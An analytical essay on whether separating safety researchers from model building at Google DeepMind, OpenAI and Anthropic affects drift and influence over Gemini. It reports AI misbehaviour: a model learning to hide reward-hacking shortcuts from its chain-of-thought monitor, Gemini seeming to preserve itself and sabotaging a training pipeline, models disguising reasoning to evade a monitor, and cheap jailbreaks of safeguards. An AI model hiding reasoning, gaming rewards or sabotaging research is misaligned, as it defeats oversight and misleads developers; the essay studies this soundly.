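Anthropic also hires people directly into this work. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that he was joining to help design Claude's character and its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He had spent more than six years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, much of it investigating the risks of advanced AI. Askell, who had worked on the ethics of GPT-3, also works on Claude's character.

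Such jobs make drift harder to recognise, though they are not drift themselves. A researcher who builds an environment that makes Claude more honest may next use the same skills to build one that makes it better at helping with software. Helpfulness is both one of the team's aims and what customers pay for. Someone could move from safety to general post-training over a couple of years without changing teams or titles, so a count based on job titles will probably miss some cases at Anthropic that it would catch at Google DeepMind.

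### The dispute over integration

Anthropic argued for combining safety research with model development in a 2023 essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*. It said that some of the most serious safety problems may appear only in very capable systems, and that many safety methods cannot be tested on weak ones. It concluded that a safety laboratory needs advanced models and, because these are so expensive, a business to pay for them. The company acknowledged that this could speed up dangerous progress, but said it hoped the benefits to safety would be worth the risk.

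Like the argument for Gopher, this one supports giving safety researchers access to large models more than it supports having them build the models. To justify running the company, Anthropic must also claim that people who worry about AI will make better decisions about it than whoever would otherwise have led the field.

Critics reply that people worried about AI sped up the race. In the subtitle of a New York Times article, Metz and colleagues (2023) wrote that the people most afraid of AI had decided to build it themselves, and that distrust between them then led to escalating competition. GPT-3 partly supports this criticism. Amodei designed the project, and Kaplan and McCandlish gave OpenAI grounds to think that a giant model would be worth the money. But Alec Radford, who was not a safety researcher, had first shown the ability that made GPT-3 famous, learning a task from a few examples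 in a prompt, and other companies had the computers to build something similar. Without the safety researchers, a model like GPT-3 would probably have arrived anyway, though perhaps a year or two later.

The charge also applies to DeepMind, and the method behind ChatGPT makes it more uncomfortable. DeepMind's safety researchers had helped develop learning from human preferences. They kept to research, but their work still contributed to the race through another company's product. Separation can stop researchers from running a model, but anyone can still use what they have published.

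Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, takes a position between Anthropic and its harshest critics. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with a relatively strong but still inadequate safety culture. The company also produces very good models, which he calls "not entirely a good thing". He thinks Anthropic looks excellent if the problems of AI safety mainly call for competent people who care about the future. If the problems are much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim whichever company leads. Both sides can therefore agree on what Anthropic's researchers do and still disagree about whether it is enough, because they may differ on how hard the problems are.

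In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reported that Coxon's post spread widely and that in the following days the heads of several leading AI companies called for development to slow down.

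Hubinger's reply is unusually strong evidence because he had strong reasons to defend the company and knows its research well. Some of Anthropic's founders are safety researchers, its alignment staff work on Claude, and a founder oversees its safety assessments. If safety required only influence inside a company, Hubinger should have been able to disagree with Coxon.

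## How many safety researchers came to lead model development

Dario Amodei went from leading OpenAI's safety team to directing GPT-3, while Rohin Shah still does safety research at Google DeepMind. Two careers are too few to tell whether the companies' arrangements explain the contrast. A better test is to list each company's safety researchers, preferably from documents written before anyone knew how their careers would turn out, and count how many came to lead a flagship model.

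### Fifteen names from DeepMind

DeepMind's 2022 hiring notice describes its two AGI safety teams but names few of their members. Krakovna's slides from March 2023 name seven people who led teams or projects: Krakovna, Shah, Geoffrey Irving, Allan Dafoe, Mary Phuong, Vladimir Mikulik and Tom Everitt. Shah and colleagues named eight more in 2024. Anca Dragan and Dave Orr helped lead the AGI safety team, while Arthur Conmy, Scott Emmons, Sebastian Farquhar, David Lindner, Neel Nanda and Alex Turner mentored newcomers through MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The team's July 2026 summary adds no new names, so the total is 15. This excludes Shane Legg, the team's sponsor, because he is a founder.

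The list has two opposing biases. It favours senior people, who are more likely than junior people to get any leadership post, so it may overstate drift in the team as a whole. But team members wrote the 2024 summary and mostly named colleagues who were still on the team, so a researcher who had moved to Gemini a year earlier would probably not appear.

Amelia Glaese was first author of the Sparrow paper and later a lead on the first Gemini, but is on none of these lists. Adding Glaese makes the roster more informative but less fair, because Glaese was added partly for having become a leader. The table includes Glaese among its 16 people, and later calculations give results with and without Glaese.

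| Outcome | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in safety at Google DeepMind, confirmed in July 2026 | 3 | Farquhar, Nanda, Shah |
| Stayed in safety at Google DeepMind, last traced in 2025 | 9 | Conmy, Dafoe, Emmons, Everitt, Krakovna, Lindner, Mikulik, Orr, Phuong |
| Left for safety work elsewhere | 1 | Irving |
| Moved to model leadership at Google | 1 | Dragan (disputed) |
| Moved to model leadership elsewhere | 1 | Glaese (disputed) |
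| Left Google, next post unclear | 1 | Turner |

The evidence is best for the three people in the first row. Shah and Farquhar wrote the July 2026 summary and named Nanda as head of the interpretability team. For the next nine, the evidence comes from author lists. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper that sets out the team's overall plan, lists eight of them among its 30 authors. The ninth, Phuong, was first author of another 2025 paper, on whether models can act stealthily and recognise their own situation.

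A paper shows what its authors worked on, but some may have changed jobs before or after it came out. If Mikulik or Krakovna now does safety research at a competitor, that doesn't change the number of safety researchers who came to lead model development. The number would rise only if one of the nine now leads a model's development. Orr is the hardest to classify, because he helped lead the AGI safety team and also worked in 2025 on a method for steering Gemini's behaviour. That is research on a flagship model, but it doesn't put him in charge of training one.

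Irving left in 2024 for the British government's AI Safety Institute, where he has continued to work on debate. He hopes to see more experiments with human participants and more data sets that test obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into parts too hard to check. Turner resigned in 2026 over Google's contract with the Pentagon.

### Whether Dragan counts

Dragan is the only person on the original list of 15 who is known to have taken a leading role in training Gemini, according to Shah as a co-lead of its post-training. She did not mention this post in *What to optimize for*, the abstract of a July 2025 talk. But she described caring less about how to optimise a system than about what it should optimise for, from her doctoral work on robot arms to her work on Gemini. That makes the move easier to understand, because what to optimise for is a central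 question in alignment research, and people who run post-training have to answer it every time they decide what to reward.

Her current job counts as model leadership, but her first one already included responsibility for Gemini Safety. If that first job was in safety research, one person in 15 moved from safety research to model leadership, but if it was partly a product job, nobody did.

Dragan was also less separate from Gemini than anyone else on the list. Her career therefore fits the theory that separation prevents drift, since the one possible case of drift occurred where separation was weakest. But if the theory's supporters decide that every safety researcher who comes to lead a model was never truly separate, no career could count against the theory.

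None of the others on the list led post-training for the first Gemini. *Gemini* names David Silver as a co-lead for fine-tuning, Melvin Johnson as lead for instruction tuning, and Ioannis Antonoglou and Julian Schrittwieser as co-leads for reinforcement-learning techniques.

### Glaese and the other authors of the quotation paper

Glaese took a more powerful post at OpenAI. In *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a February 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, Mia Glaese was introduced as a vice president of research and named three teams under the post, which were Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), human data and alignment. Mia Glaese is almost certainly the same person as DeepMind's Amelia Glaese, because the first Gemini report lists DeepMind papers under both names, including two that Irving also co-wrote.

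One of the human data team's projects shows why such a job is hard to classify, because it served both a safety policy and the competition to build better coding agents. OpenAI wanted to track its models' programming ability as part of its Preparedness Framework, which deals with severe risks. It tried a public test, SWE-bench, but some of the problems were faulty and even a capable model would fail them. The human data team and a testing team hired almost a hundred software engineers to check the problems, with three experts judging each one independently, and kept about 500. AI companies then used the improved test, SWE-bench Verified, as a main measure of progress in coding.

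Overseeing the Codex team looks like directing general capability, so Glaese probably meets that part of the definition. It is less clear whether DeepMind hired Glaese for safety research. Glaese's responsibilities also moved back towards safety in July 2026, when OpenAI put all its safety teams under the same post. In February, Glaese would have counted as a safety researcher who had become a model leader, but by August Glaese was head of safety at OpenAI.

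Including Glaese fairly means also including the colleagues who did the same work. In 2022 Irving's team listed among its papers one on teaching a model to support its answers with quotations. The paper had 11 authors, including Glaese, Irving and Mikulik. Adding those not already among the original 15 brings the roster to 24. One of the people added, Maja Trebacz, is now on OpenAI's safety team, where her work includes scalable oversight and automatic review of coding agents, according to MATS.

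That leaves seven authors whose later careers are unknown. If none of them leads a flagship model, there are at most two cases of drift among the 24, or 8 percent. If all seven do, there are at most nine, or 38 percent. The true figure is probably much closer to 8 percent.

The quotation paper also helps compare DeepMind's two old safety teams. Five people on the 2023 slides worked in Shah's Alignment Team, which was further from model building, and none of them is known to have led a flagship model. Glaese was associated with Irving's Scalable Alignment Team, which worked closely with large models. We would expect this pattern if experience with models leads safety researchers to drift toward model development. But Irving had more of that experience than almost anyone in safety, and he went to work for a government.

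### Comparable groups at OpenAI and Anthropic

For OpenAI, a reasonable starting point is the 2019 study that applied learning from human preferences to GPT-2. It appeared before GPT-3, so starting there does not select people for their work on that model. Besides Alec Radford, who was not a safety researcher, the study had seven authors, Amodei, Tom Brown, Paul Christiano, Irving, Jeffrey Wu, Daniel Ziegler and Nisan Stiennon.

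Amodei clearly drifted from safety research to leading model development. Brown's case is disputed, because he helped build GPT-3 and then took charge of computing resources at Anthropic, which is essential to scaling but not quite the same as directing it. Christiano left for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for alignment methods that would work however large models become. He was one of its two researchers when *ARC is hiring!* advertised posts for early 2022. Irving moved to DeepMind's safety staff, and Wu was still working with OpenAI's alignment team in 2022. Neither Ziegler nor Stiennon is known to have led a flagship model.

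The 2022 InstructGPT paper would give a larger group, but its 20 authors include John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, and others who were not safety researchers. Several of its safety authors stayed in safety research. Jan Leike went to Anthropic's alignment team, and Katarina Slama became a research scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute. Long Ouyang led both the InstructGPT work and work on post-training GPT-4. That may count as drift from safety research into model development, though the alignment team was already doing this kind of training for OpenAI's products.

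Anthropic's founders chose their own jobs, so they belong on a different sort of list. The six with the best-documented research or policy careers are Amodei, Brown, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Chris Olah and Jack Clark. All but Olah and Clark took jobs that affect how the company builds or scales its models. But Kaplan and McCandlish were already scaling researchers at OpenAI, so they hardly count as safety researchers who changed course.

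| Group | How chosen | Clear cases | Including disputed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind safety researchers | Named in the 2023 slides or the 2024 summary | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| OpenAI safety researchers | Wrote the 2019 preferences study, Radford excepted | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Anthropic founders | Best-documented research or policy careers | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Amodei and Brown are in both of the last two groups, so adding the groups together would count them twice. Fewer of Anthropic's leaders therefore moved from safety research to model development than its reputation as a company run by former safety researchers suggests. Many of its leaders cared about safety and were already building models.

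### What such small numbers can prove

Suppose that each of *n* safety researchers has the same chance, *p*, of coming to lead a flagship model, and that one person's move does not affect another's. The chance that nobody moves is then

(1 − *p*)^*n*

To find the highest rate that is still compatible with seeing no moves, at 95 percent confidence, one sets this chance to 5 percent and solves for *p*:

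*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 40 people and no moves, *p* comes to about 7 percent. In other words, even if one safety researcher in 14 tended to drift, a group of 40 could easily contain none who had. If one person did move, the calculation has to allow for either no moves or one:

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) = 0.05

The real groups are smaller than 40, so their limits are much higher.

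| Group | People who moved | Share | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary group of 40 | 0 | 0% | 7% |
| DeepMind, without Dragan's move | 0 of 15 | 0% | 18% |
| DeepMind, with Dragan's move | 1 of 15 | 7% | 28% |
| DeepMind, with Dragan's move and Glaese added | 2 of 16 | 13% | 34% |
| OpenAI, Amodei only | 1 of 7 | 14% | 52% |
| OpenAI, Amodei and Brown | 2 of 7 | 29% | 66% |

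Even on the reading most favourable to separation, the true rate at DeepMind could be as high as 18 percent, which is more than the share observed at OpenAI when only Amodei counts. OpenAI's true rate could also be far lower than its observed share. If the group were the safety team of July 2017, which consisted of Amodei and Christiano, one of the two came to lead model development, and one in two is consistent with almost any true rate.

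The difference between the two companies could easily be luck. Counting Dragan and Brown, there is one move among 15 entries at one company and two among seven at the other, with Irving entered once for each. If those 22 entries were split at random into groups of the same sizes, the smaller group would get at least two of the three moves about 23 percent of the time. Dropping Dragan but keeping Brown resolves both disputes in favour of the theory and makes the contrast as strong as possible, with no moves among 15 entries against two among seven. Chance would still put both moves in the smaller group about 9 percent of the time.

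Tracing everyone on the AGI safety team would show what happened to that team, but not how strongly separation would affect the next one. The team had only 50 members in 2024, even by the widest count Shah and colleagues gave. If none of them had moved, the highest rate compatible with that result would still be about 6 percent. Bringing it below 5 percent would require 59 people with no moves.

These calculations also make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together, so their careers are closer to one event than to six independent ones. The DeepMind researchers have also had less time to move into model development. The OpenAI list starts in 2019, while eight of the 15 DeepMind names come from a summary published in 2024. A researcher can spend five years in safety before leading model development, so some of those eight may still do so.

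### Google had plenty of model builders

Safety researchers at DeepMind could rarely come to lead model development because few leadership posts were open to them. If so, we would expect Google to have filled those posts with people who already had a record of building models, and few of the leaders to have been safety researchers even if nothing kept safety researchers from working on the product.

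One version of the first Gemini report names 34 leads, not counting those for the Gemini app. Seven of them, including Glaese, had co-written the Gopher paper. Silver, Antonoglou and Schrittwieser had worked on AlphaGo. Google could choose from some of the world's best-known specialists when it needed someone to oversee reinforcement learning.

Google DeepMind also didn't need its safety teams to supply people who understood human feedback. Robert Dadashi had researched reinforcement learning since 2019, including learning from human feedback. According to *Robert Dadashi's Homepage*, he built the human feedback part of the training for the first version of Bard, Google's early chatbot, around the start of 2023. Late that year he began leading post-training for Gemma, Google's family of openly available models. At OpenAI, by contrast, the alignment team produced InstructGPT, so its members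 were the obvious people to ask for this expertise.

The same pattern held for the top position in 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu was already Google's chief AI architect when he succeeded Hassabis, according to Pichai and Hassabis.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Google DeepMind has about 6,000 employees, so a safety team of 50 is less than one percent of them. If the company had picked its 34 Gemini leads by lottery from a staff of that size, the expected number from the team would have been

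34 × 50 / 6,000 ≈ 0.3

The most likely number of safety researchers among the first leads would therefore have been zero. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different years and many employees are not researchers. Counting only researchers would raise the expected number, but the safety team was also smaller when Google chose the first leads, which would lower it. OpenAI's two safety researchers in July 2017 were nearly four percent of a staff of 55, at a company about to create many senior posts. The roster does not rule out this explanation, under which the number would be close to zero even without separation.

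It does not explain every career, however. After working on Gopher and Sparrow, Irving was as well qualified as many of the people who led Gemini, but he left Google. His choice suggests that some safety researchers stayed out of model leadership because they preferred other work, whatever posts were available.

### London and the kind of people DeepMind hired

DeepMind's safety teams were mainly in London, far from Google's product headquarters in California. If distance kept them from leading model development, London colleagues in other fields should have had the same difficulty, and safety staff in California should have moved into those roles more often than those in London.

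Borgeaud, Katie Millican and Tom Hennigan all worked on Gopher at DeepMind, a London company, and later became Gemini leads. Dadashi leads Gemma's post-training from Paris. Working outside California therefore did not prevent researchers from leading model development. Being in California may still have helped, because Dragan, the one person on the original list who came to help lead Gemini's training, also ran a laboratory at Berkeley. Location may matter more in future if Google is concentrating its AI leadership in California, as The Straits Times reported.

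DeepMind may also have hired people who were unlikely to lead the development of a large model at any company. Everitt studies the causes of agents' behaviour, Dafoe came to the company's safety work through strategy and governance, and much of Shah's old team worked on arguments about future systems. If hiring explains why few safety researchers moved into leading model development, conceptual researchers should have stayed in safety at every company, and researchers with engineering experience should have moved even where the safety team was separate.

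The careers of Olah and Christiano show that researchers could work at OpenAI, close to model development, and stay in safety. Glaese's career fits the other half of the prediction. But the roster is too small to distinguish the effect of hiring from the effect of separation, partly because each reinforces the other. A team that doesn't build models attracts people who don't want to build them, and its members then get little practice at building them. Comparing researchers who joined with similar skills and went to different teams could separate the two causes, but DeepMind has never assigned people to teams at random.

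### Founders, employees and people who left

Amodei directed GPT-3 while he was still an OpenAI employee, before he co-founded Anthropic. The contrast with Anthropic therefore can't be due only to founders being able to appoint themselves to leadership posts, whereas employees need someone else to offer them one.

DeepMind's safety researchers resemble Anthropic's safety employees far more than its founders. Leike, Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith all joined Anthropic as employees in safety jobs, and none is known to have moved into general model development. If most such employees stay in safety, working closely with a flagship model may cause much less drift away from safety work than the founders' careers suggest, and separation would prevent little.

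Finally, DeepMind safety researchers who wanted to build models may have left to do it elsewhere. Separation would then have changed where they built models without keeping them in safety research. If so, several former DeepMind safety researchers should be leading model development at other companies. They would have had opportunities, since Wiblin noted in December 2025 that Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI.

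Most of the known departures count against this explanation. Irving, Leike and Trebacz all left for safety jobs, and Farquhar and Shah say that many other former members of their team did too. But Farquhar and Shah were writing to attract recruits and had no particular reason to mention anyone who left to build models. Glaese is the only known leaver who may fit the explanation. The next people to check are the seven quotation-paper authors who haven't been traced, because they had trained a large language model on human judgements just before AI companies began looking for people who could do that.

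## What separation cost in influence over Gemini

It is easier to study how separation affected safety staff's influence over Gemini than whether it prevented drift. Outsiders can see how Google releases Gemini and can test the models, while the careers of a few dozen people are too few to show whether separation prevented drift. The best evidence of influence would be a release that safety staff changed, or safety research that was built into Gemini or the system that runs it. Outside ratings are cruder evidence, but they allow a comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic, where safety researchers worked closer to the product.

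### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing safety report

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a "troubling breach of trust" in an open letter to Hassabis published by the campaign group PauseAI (2025). Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro five months earlier without a report on its safety tests. According to TIME, the signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner.

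Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. It promised to test models before deploying them, with independent evaluators taking part "as appropriate". It also promised to be open with the public about the testing and to disclose whether and how governments and other outsiders took part.

On 25 March 2025, anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free, but Google had published nothing about its safety testing. A PauseAI timeline describes the model as arguably the most capable any company had released by then. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card, the usual summary of a model and its tests, because the company considered the release "experimental". Six days later, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported critics' view that Google had also broken promises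 to the US government. Google published its first safety document for the model nearly a month after the release, and the parliamentarians called it minimal.

Calling a model "experimental" is a weak excuse when everyone can use it. The label warns users to expect faults, but a model with faults could still give someone help with a weapon.

Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. But Google told TIME that it gave the institute the model only after the release. The words "as appropriate" arguably allowed Google to leave the institute out before the launch, but they do not excuse saying nothing for weeks about its own tests.

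The late report suggests that safety staff could not, or did not try to, delay the launch until the public could read the results. It does not prove that the testing was late, and nobody showed that the release caused serious harm. Google has not said whether anyone on the AGI safety team, in Gemini Safety or on the AI responsibility team asked for a delay. The case is therefore evidence about safety staff in general, but only weak evidence about the AGI safety team, which mainly contributed tests for severe dangers.

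Google did better with the next generation of Gemini. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out the same month as the model and covered weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, with an exploratory section on misalignment. The parliamentarians' criticism and the growing number of Google teams working on the framework may have helped.

In October 2026, Google restricted the release of Gemini 4 Argon, giving it first to a select group of trusted cyber defenders (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). This let defenders look for weaknesses before attackers had the same tool. Safety concerns plausibly shaped the decision, but Google did not credit the AGI safety team with it, and Anthropic had already restricted access to a powerful model of its own.

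### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Later that month, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a mistake in a training run. Google had penalised a model for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts to a high score, and had accidentally applied the penalty to the model's chain of thought as well. The model could therefore avoid some of the penalty by not writing about its shortcuts, even if it kept taking them.

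Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report on a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the chain of thought, while features of the model's solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

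A rough calculation shows what this would mean for someone monitoring the model. Suppose it took 100 shortcuts at the start, and treat the 26 percent rise as a rise in their number:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The monitor would still have about 80 shortcuts to find by reading, but it would miss four times as many as before. Anyone who looked only at the 61 percent fall would have thought the model was improving.

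In a comparable run, the researchers hid the chain of thought from the scoring system, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports the explanation that the penalty caused the change, though two runs are limited evidence.

The episode is also some evidence that the safety team had influence. Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and it published the result to illustrate why. The AGI safety team had spent two years arguing that companies should preserve readable reasoning, and had developed a method for judging when training might damage it. A company that ignored this research would have had little reason to check an old training run for the effect, let alone publish an embarrassing result.

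But the penalty still reached the reasoning, because the training code for this run did not enforce the policy. Google found the effect only after training, when it analysed the run. Safety researchers who work on such runs every day might have caught the error sooner, which is one of the arguments against separation. But the people who set up this run presumably knew the code well and still made the mistake. Google's account does not identify who noticed the error, so it is unclear whether the AGI safety team had any part in the discovery.

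Cheng also raised a concern about Gemini's score on CoTControl, a test of how well a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any model current in October 2026, and even weaker Gemini models scored higher than OpenAI's. A high score is bad for monitoring because the model might be able to leave a plan out of its reasoning. Google could not have known the score when it released the model, because the test did not exist yet. Nothing links the score to an accidental penalty, but it suggests that Gemini was not especially easy to monitor, even though Google's own researchers had helped make monitoring a priority.

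### Safety work in the systems around Gemini

The AGI safety team's best documented contribution to the public product is still its work on probes that detect harmful requests. The team has also changed how Google uses models internally. Shah and Farquhar report that it worked with Google's security staff to build monitoring systems and add them to the AI agents employees use. This work belongs to AI control, which aims to prevent serious harm even if a model is misaligned. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on it.

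A monitor on an internal agent is easier to install than a change to Gemini's weights, because it does not have to work for a billion users and its false alarms inconvenience only colleagues. Internal agents also write code and take part in research, so a misaligned one could do a lot of damage before any public release. For a team concerned mainly with severe risks, influence over these agents may matter more than a small improvement in the chatbot.

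The team also develops tests for whether Gemini would work against its users or developers. One test puts a model in situations taken from real use where it could sabotage something, and checks whether it does. Realism matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The team found that Gemini sometimes behaved worse because it treated the exercise as a test of strategic ability, although the usual worry is that a model will behave better. In another case, Gemini seemed to be trying to preserve itself, and the researchers traced this to ambiguous instructions.

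Such findings can stop Google from fixing the wrong problem. By October 2026, Google had devoted about 30 pages or more of the Argon report to loss of control, including an assessment of the model's alignment. But pages in a report are weaker evidence of influence over Gemini than a monitor in use, because a company can publish a thorough assessment of a model it would have released anyway.

### How outsiders rate the three companies

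The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) compares nine AI companies. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies in the areas they knew best and could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six areas, counting an A as 4.0, a C as 2.0 and an F as zero.

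| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

Google DeepMind came third of the nine companies, close to OpenAI and about two thirds of a grade behind Anthropic. No company scored higher than a C+.

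The largest gap between Google and Anthropic is in governance, which covers a company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers. Reviewers criticised Google DeepMind over complaints of retaliation and over staff dissent about military contracts. Moving safety researchers closer to Gemini's training would not change any of this. The two companies tied on risk assessment, which includes tests for dangerous capabilities. That reflects well on the people who run Google's tests, but a separate team can test a model without any power over how others train it.

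The index grades companies partly on whether they answered the institute's own survey and whether they endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, neither of which reveals much about Gemini. The institute acknowledges that it depends on what companies disclose, cannot check their claims, and may undervalue things that are hard to observe, such as safety culture. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether Google scored slightly below OpenAI because reviewers generally agreed or because one graded it harshly. The evidence predates Gemini 4 and the reorganisations of August and September.

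Attacks on the models themselves provide more direct evidence. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get each of four models to reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 could each be broken for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held.

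This is Google's worst result in any of the comparisons, and it concerns the kind of misuse that the probes were meant to reduce. The model's age may partly explain it, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was already out when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. Google had also been slow to start working against jailbreaks. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard consisted entirely of defences that other developers already used in production, so Google could have done better without a research breakthrough.

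Researchers at Anthropic looking for misbehaviour that nobody had asked for found cases of models from several companies secretly sabotaging AI research they objected to. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined a training pipeline. Anthropic competes with Google and chose the clearest transcripts as its examples, so the case shows that Gemini could behave this way but gives little evidence of how often it did.

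### Criticism of the Frontier Safety Framework

Zach Stein-Perlman, who created the website AI Lab Watch to track companies' safety practices, called the first version of the framework weak and unambitious. Both he and Zvi Mowshowitz objected that it stated aims instead of commitments. For example, Google DeepMind only aimed to test its models on a regular schedule, which left it free to miss a round of tests.

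The AGI safety team accepted this criticism in 2024 but cared more about whether the work got done. Version 2 was clearer about safeguards but did not resolve the criticism, because it still set expectations rather than making promises.

By 2026 the dispute had shifted to who makes decisions about deployment. The Future of Life Institute could not identify a body inside Google that could halt a deployment independently of executives. It recommended a clear decision maker, an executive responsible for risk and an independent audit. Reviewers also wanted measurable thresholds, so that outsiders could tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

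The AGI safety team shares some of the interest in measurement. It worked with the research group Epoch AI to develop a way to combine many benchmarks into one rough score for a model's overall ability. Shah and Farquhar say this helps them decide which models most need testing, and argue that approximate numbers let a company make decisions that once required an expert. That is a good reason to measure, but measurement limits what executives do only if they have agreed in advance how to respond when a model reaches a given score.

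In the institute's survey, Google described its framework as fully implemented, Anthropic described its own as substantially implemented, and OpenAI said that implementation was still in progress. Google's answer does not necessarily reflect greater effort, because a framework with few firm requirements is easier to implement in full.

Google's survey answers were also inconsistent about which models count as new. Google made what it called very minor fine-tuning changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release, and did not mention them in the model card. It said that it gives such details in its full framework reports, and that its last "new" flagship under the framework was the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. But when another question asked about tests on its "last release of a new model", it linked to the 3.1 Pro model card. The changes may well have been harmless, but if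 Google can decide that a stronger model is not new, it can also decide when its fullest reporting applies.

The index's reviewers made a more serious charge, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its safety framework. The loss was smaller than it sounds, since even the first version offered alternatives to a pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also weakened their commitments. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined such frameworks across the industry. Anthropic's policy is overseen by a founder who helps lead research, so close ties between safety and model development did not prevent that retreat.

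Google's framework went further than OpenAI's rules on one smaller point. Google aims to share information with governments if a model poses a serious, unresolved risk to public safety. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify anyone outside the company when a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk.

### Influence beyond Gemini

A separate team can also affect AI safety through research that other companies use. The AGI safety team's strongest claim to this kind of influence concerns the chain of thought. Shah and Farquhar recall that a couple of years earlier, researchers commonly thought the chain of thought was too unreliable to be useful, because the reasons models give are often not their real ones.

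The team replied that this happens mostly on easy tasks, where a model can answer without writing out its reasoning, so the steps it writes can say anything. On hard tasks, which would include many dangerous plans, the model needs the written steps to get the right answer, so they have to contain real information.

To test this, the team gave Gemini difficult science questions and told it to disguise its reasoning as work on a different subject. A second model read the reasoning and tried to detect the disguise. Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro could not fool it without getting many more answers wrong. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, ran the experiment on models from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that they struggled too. An outside group could therefore use Google's test to study its competitors' models, although nobody on the AGI safety team was in charge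 of a flagship model.

The accidental penalty exposes a gap in the argument. A model needs very little reasoning to pass a test by copying the expected answer into its code, and it can learn to leave that reasoning out. Monitoring is most reliable against long, complicated schemes, because the model needs to write down its reasoning to carry them out. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute was more sceptical and called monitoring the chain of thought untrustworthy. Others objected that detecting a problem does not prevent it.

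Shah and Farquhar have the impression that their work meaningfully changed opinion in the field and led to a tentative consensus that readable reasoning is worth preserving, though they have an interest in believing this. Researchers from many organisations signed the position paper that made the case, and OpenAI has published its own tests of how easy models are to monitor, so the AGI safety team probably sped up the change without being its only cause. That is still a large achievement for a team with no authority over other companies, and running Gemini would not have made it much easier.

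Meta has since followed Google in covering loss of control in its safety framework, though that does not prove Meta took the idea from Google. Epoch AI runs a public index using the AGI safety team's scale for comparing benchmarks, and members of the team advised more than 70 outside research projects in two years. Gram, the team's automated tool for finding signs of sabotage, in turn builds on Petri, a tool from Anthropic.

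Researchers can use this sort of influence to persuade competitors to preserve readable reasoning, because developers find it useful and give up fairly little to keep it. Researchers are much less likely to persuade anyone to delay a profitable model.

### Why Anthropic did better and OpenAI barely did

Anthropic did better than Google on most of these measures. OpenAI's lead over Google was much smaller. Its safeguards worked when Gemini's failed, but its index score was only 0.27 points higher, and its overall grade had fallen since the previous edition. OpenAI also rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o in 2024, and it told the institute that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. Putting safety staff close to the product does not guarantee them enough time.

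Google's size explains some of its difficulties, because many teams have a say in any change to Gemini. This should slow all complicated changes, whether or not they concern safety, and it would do so even if every safety researcher worked on Gemini. Size is a poor explanation for the late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, because publishing a document doesn't require rebuilding the system that runs the model.

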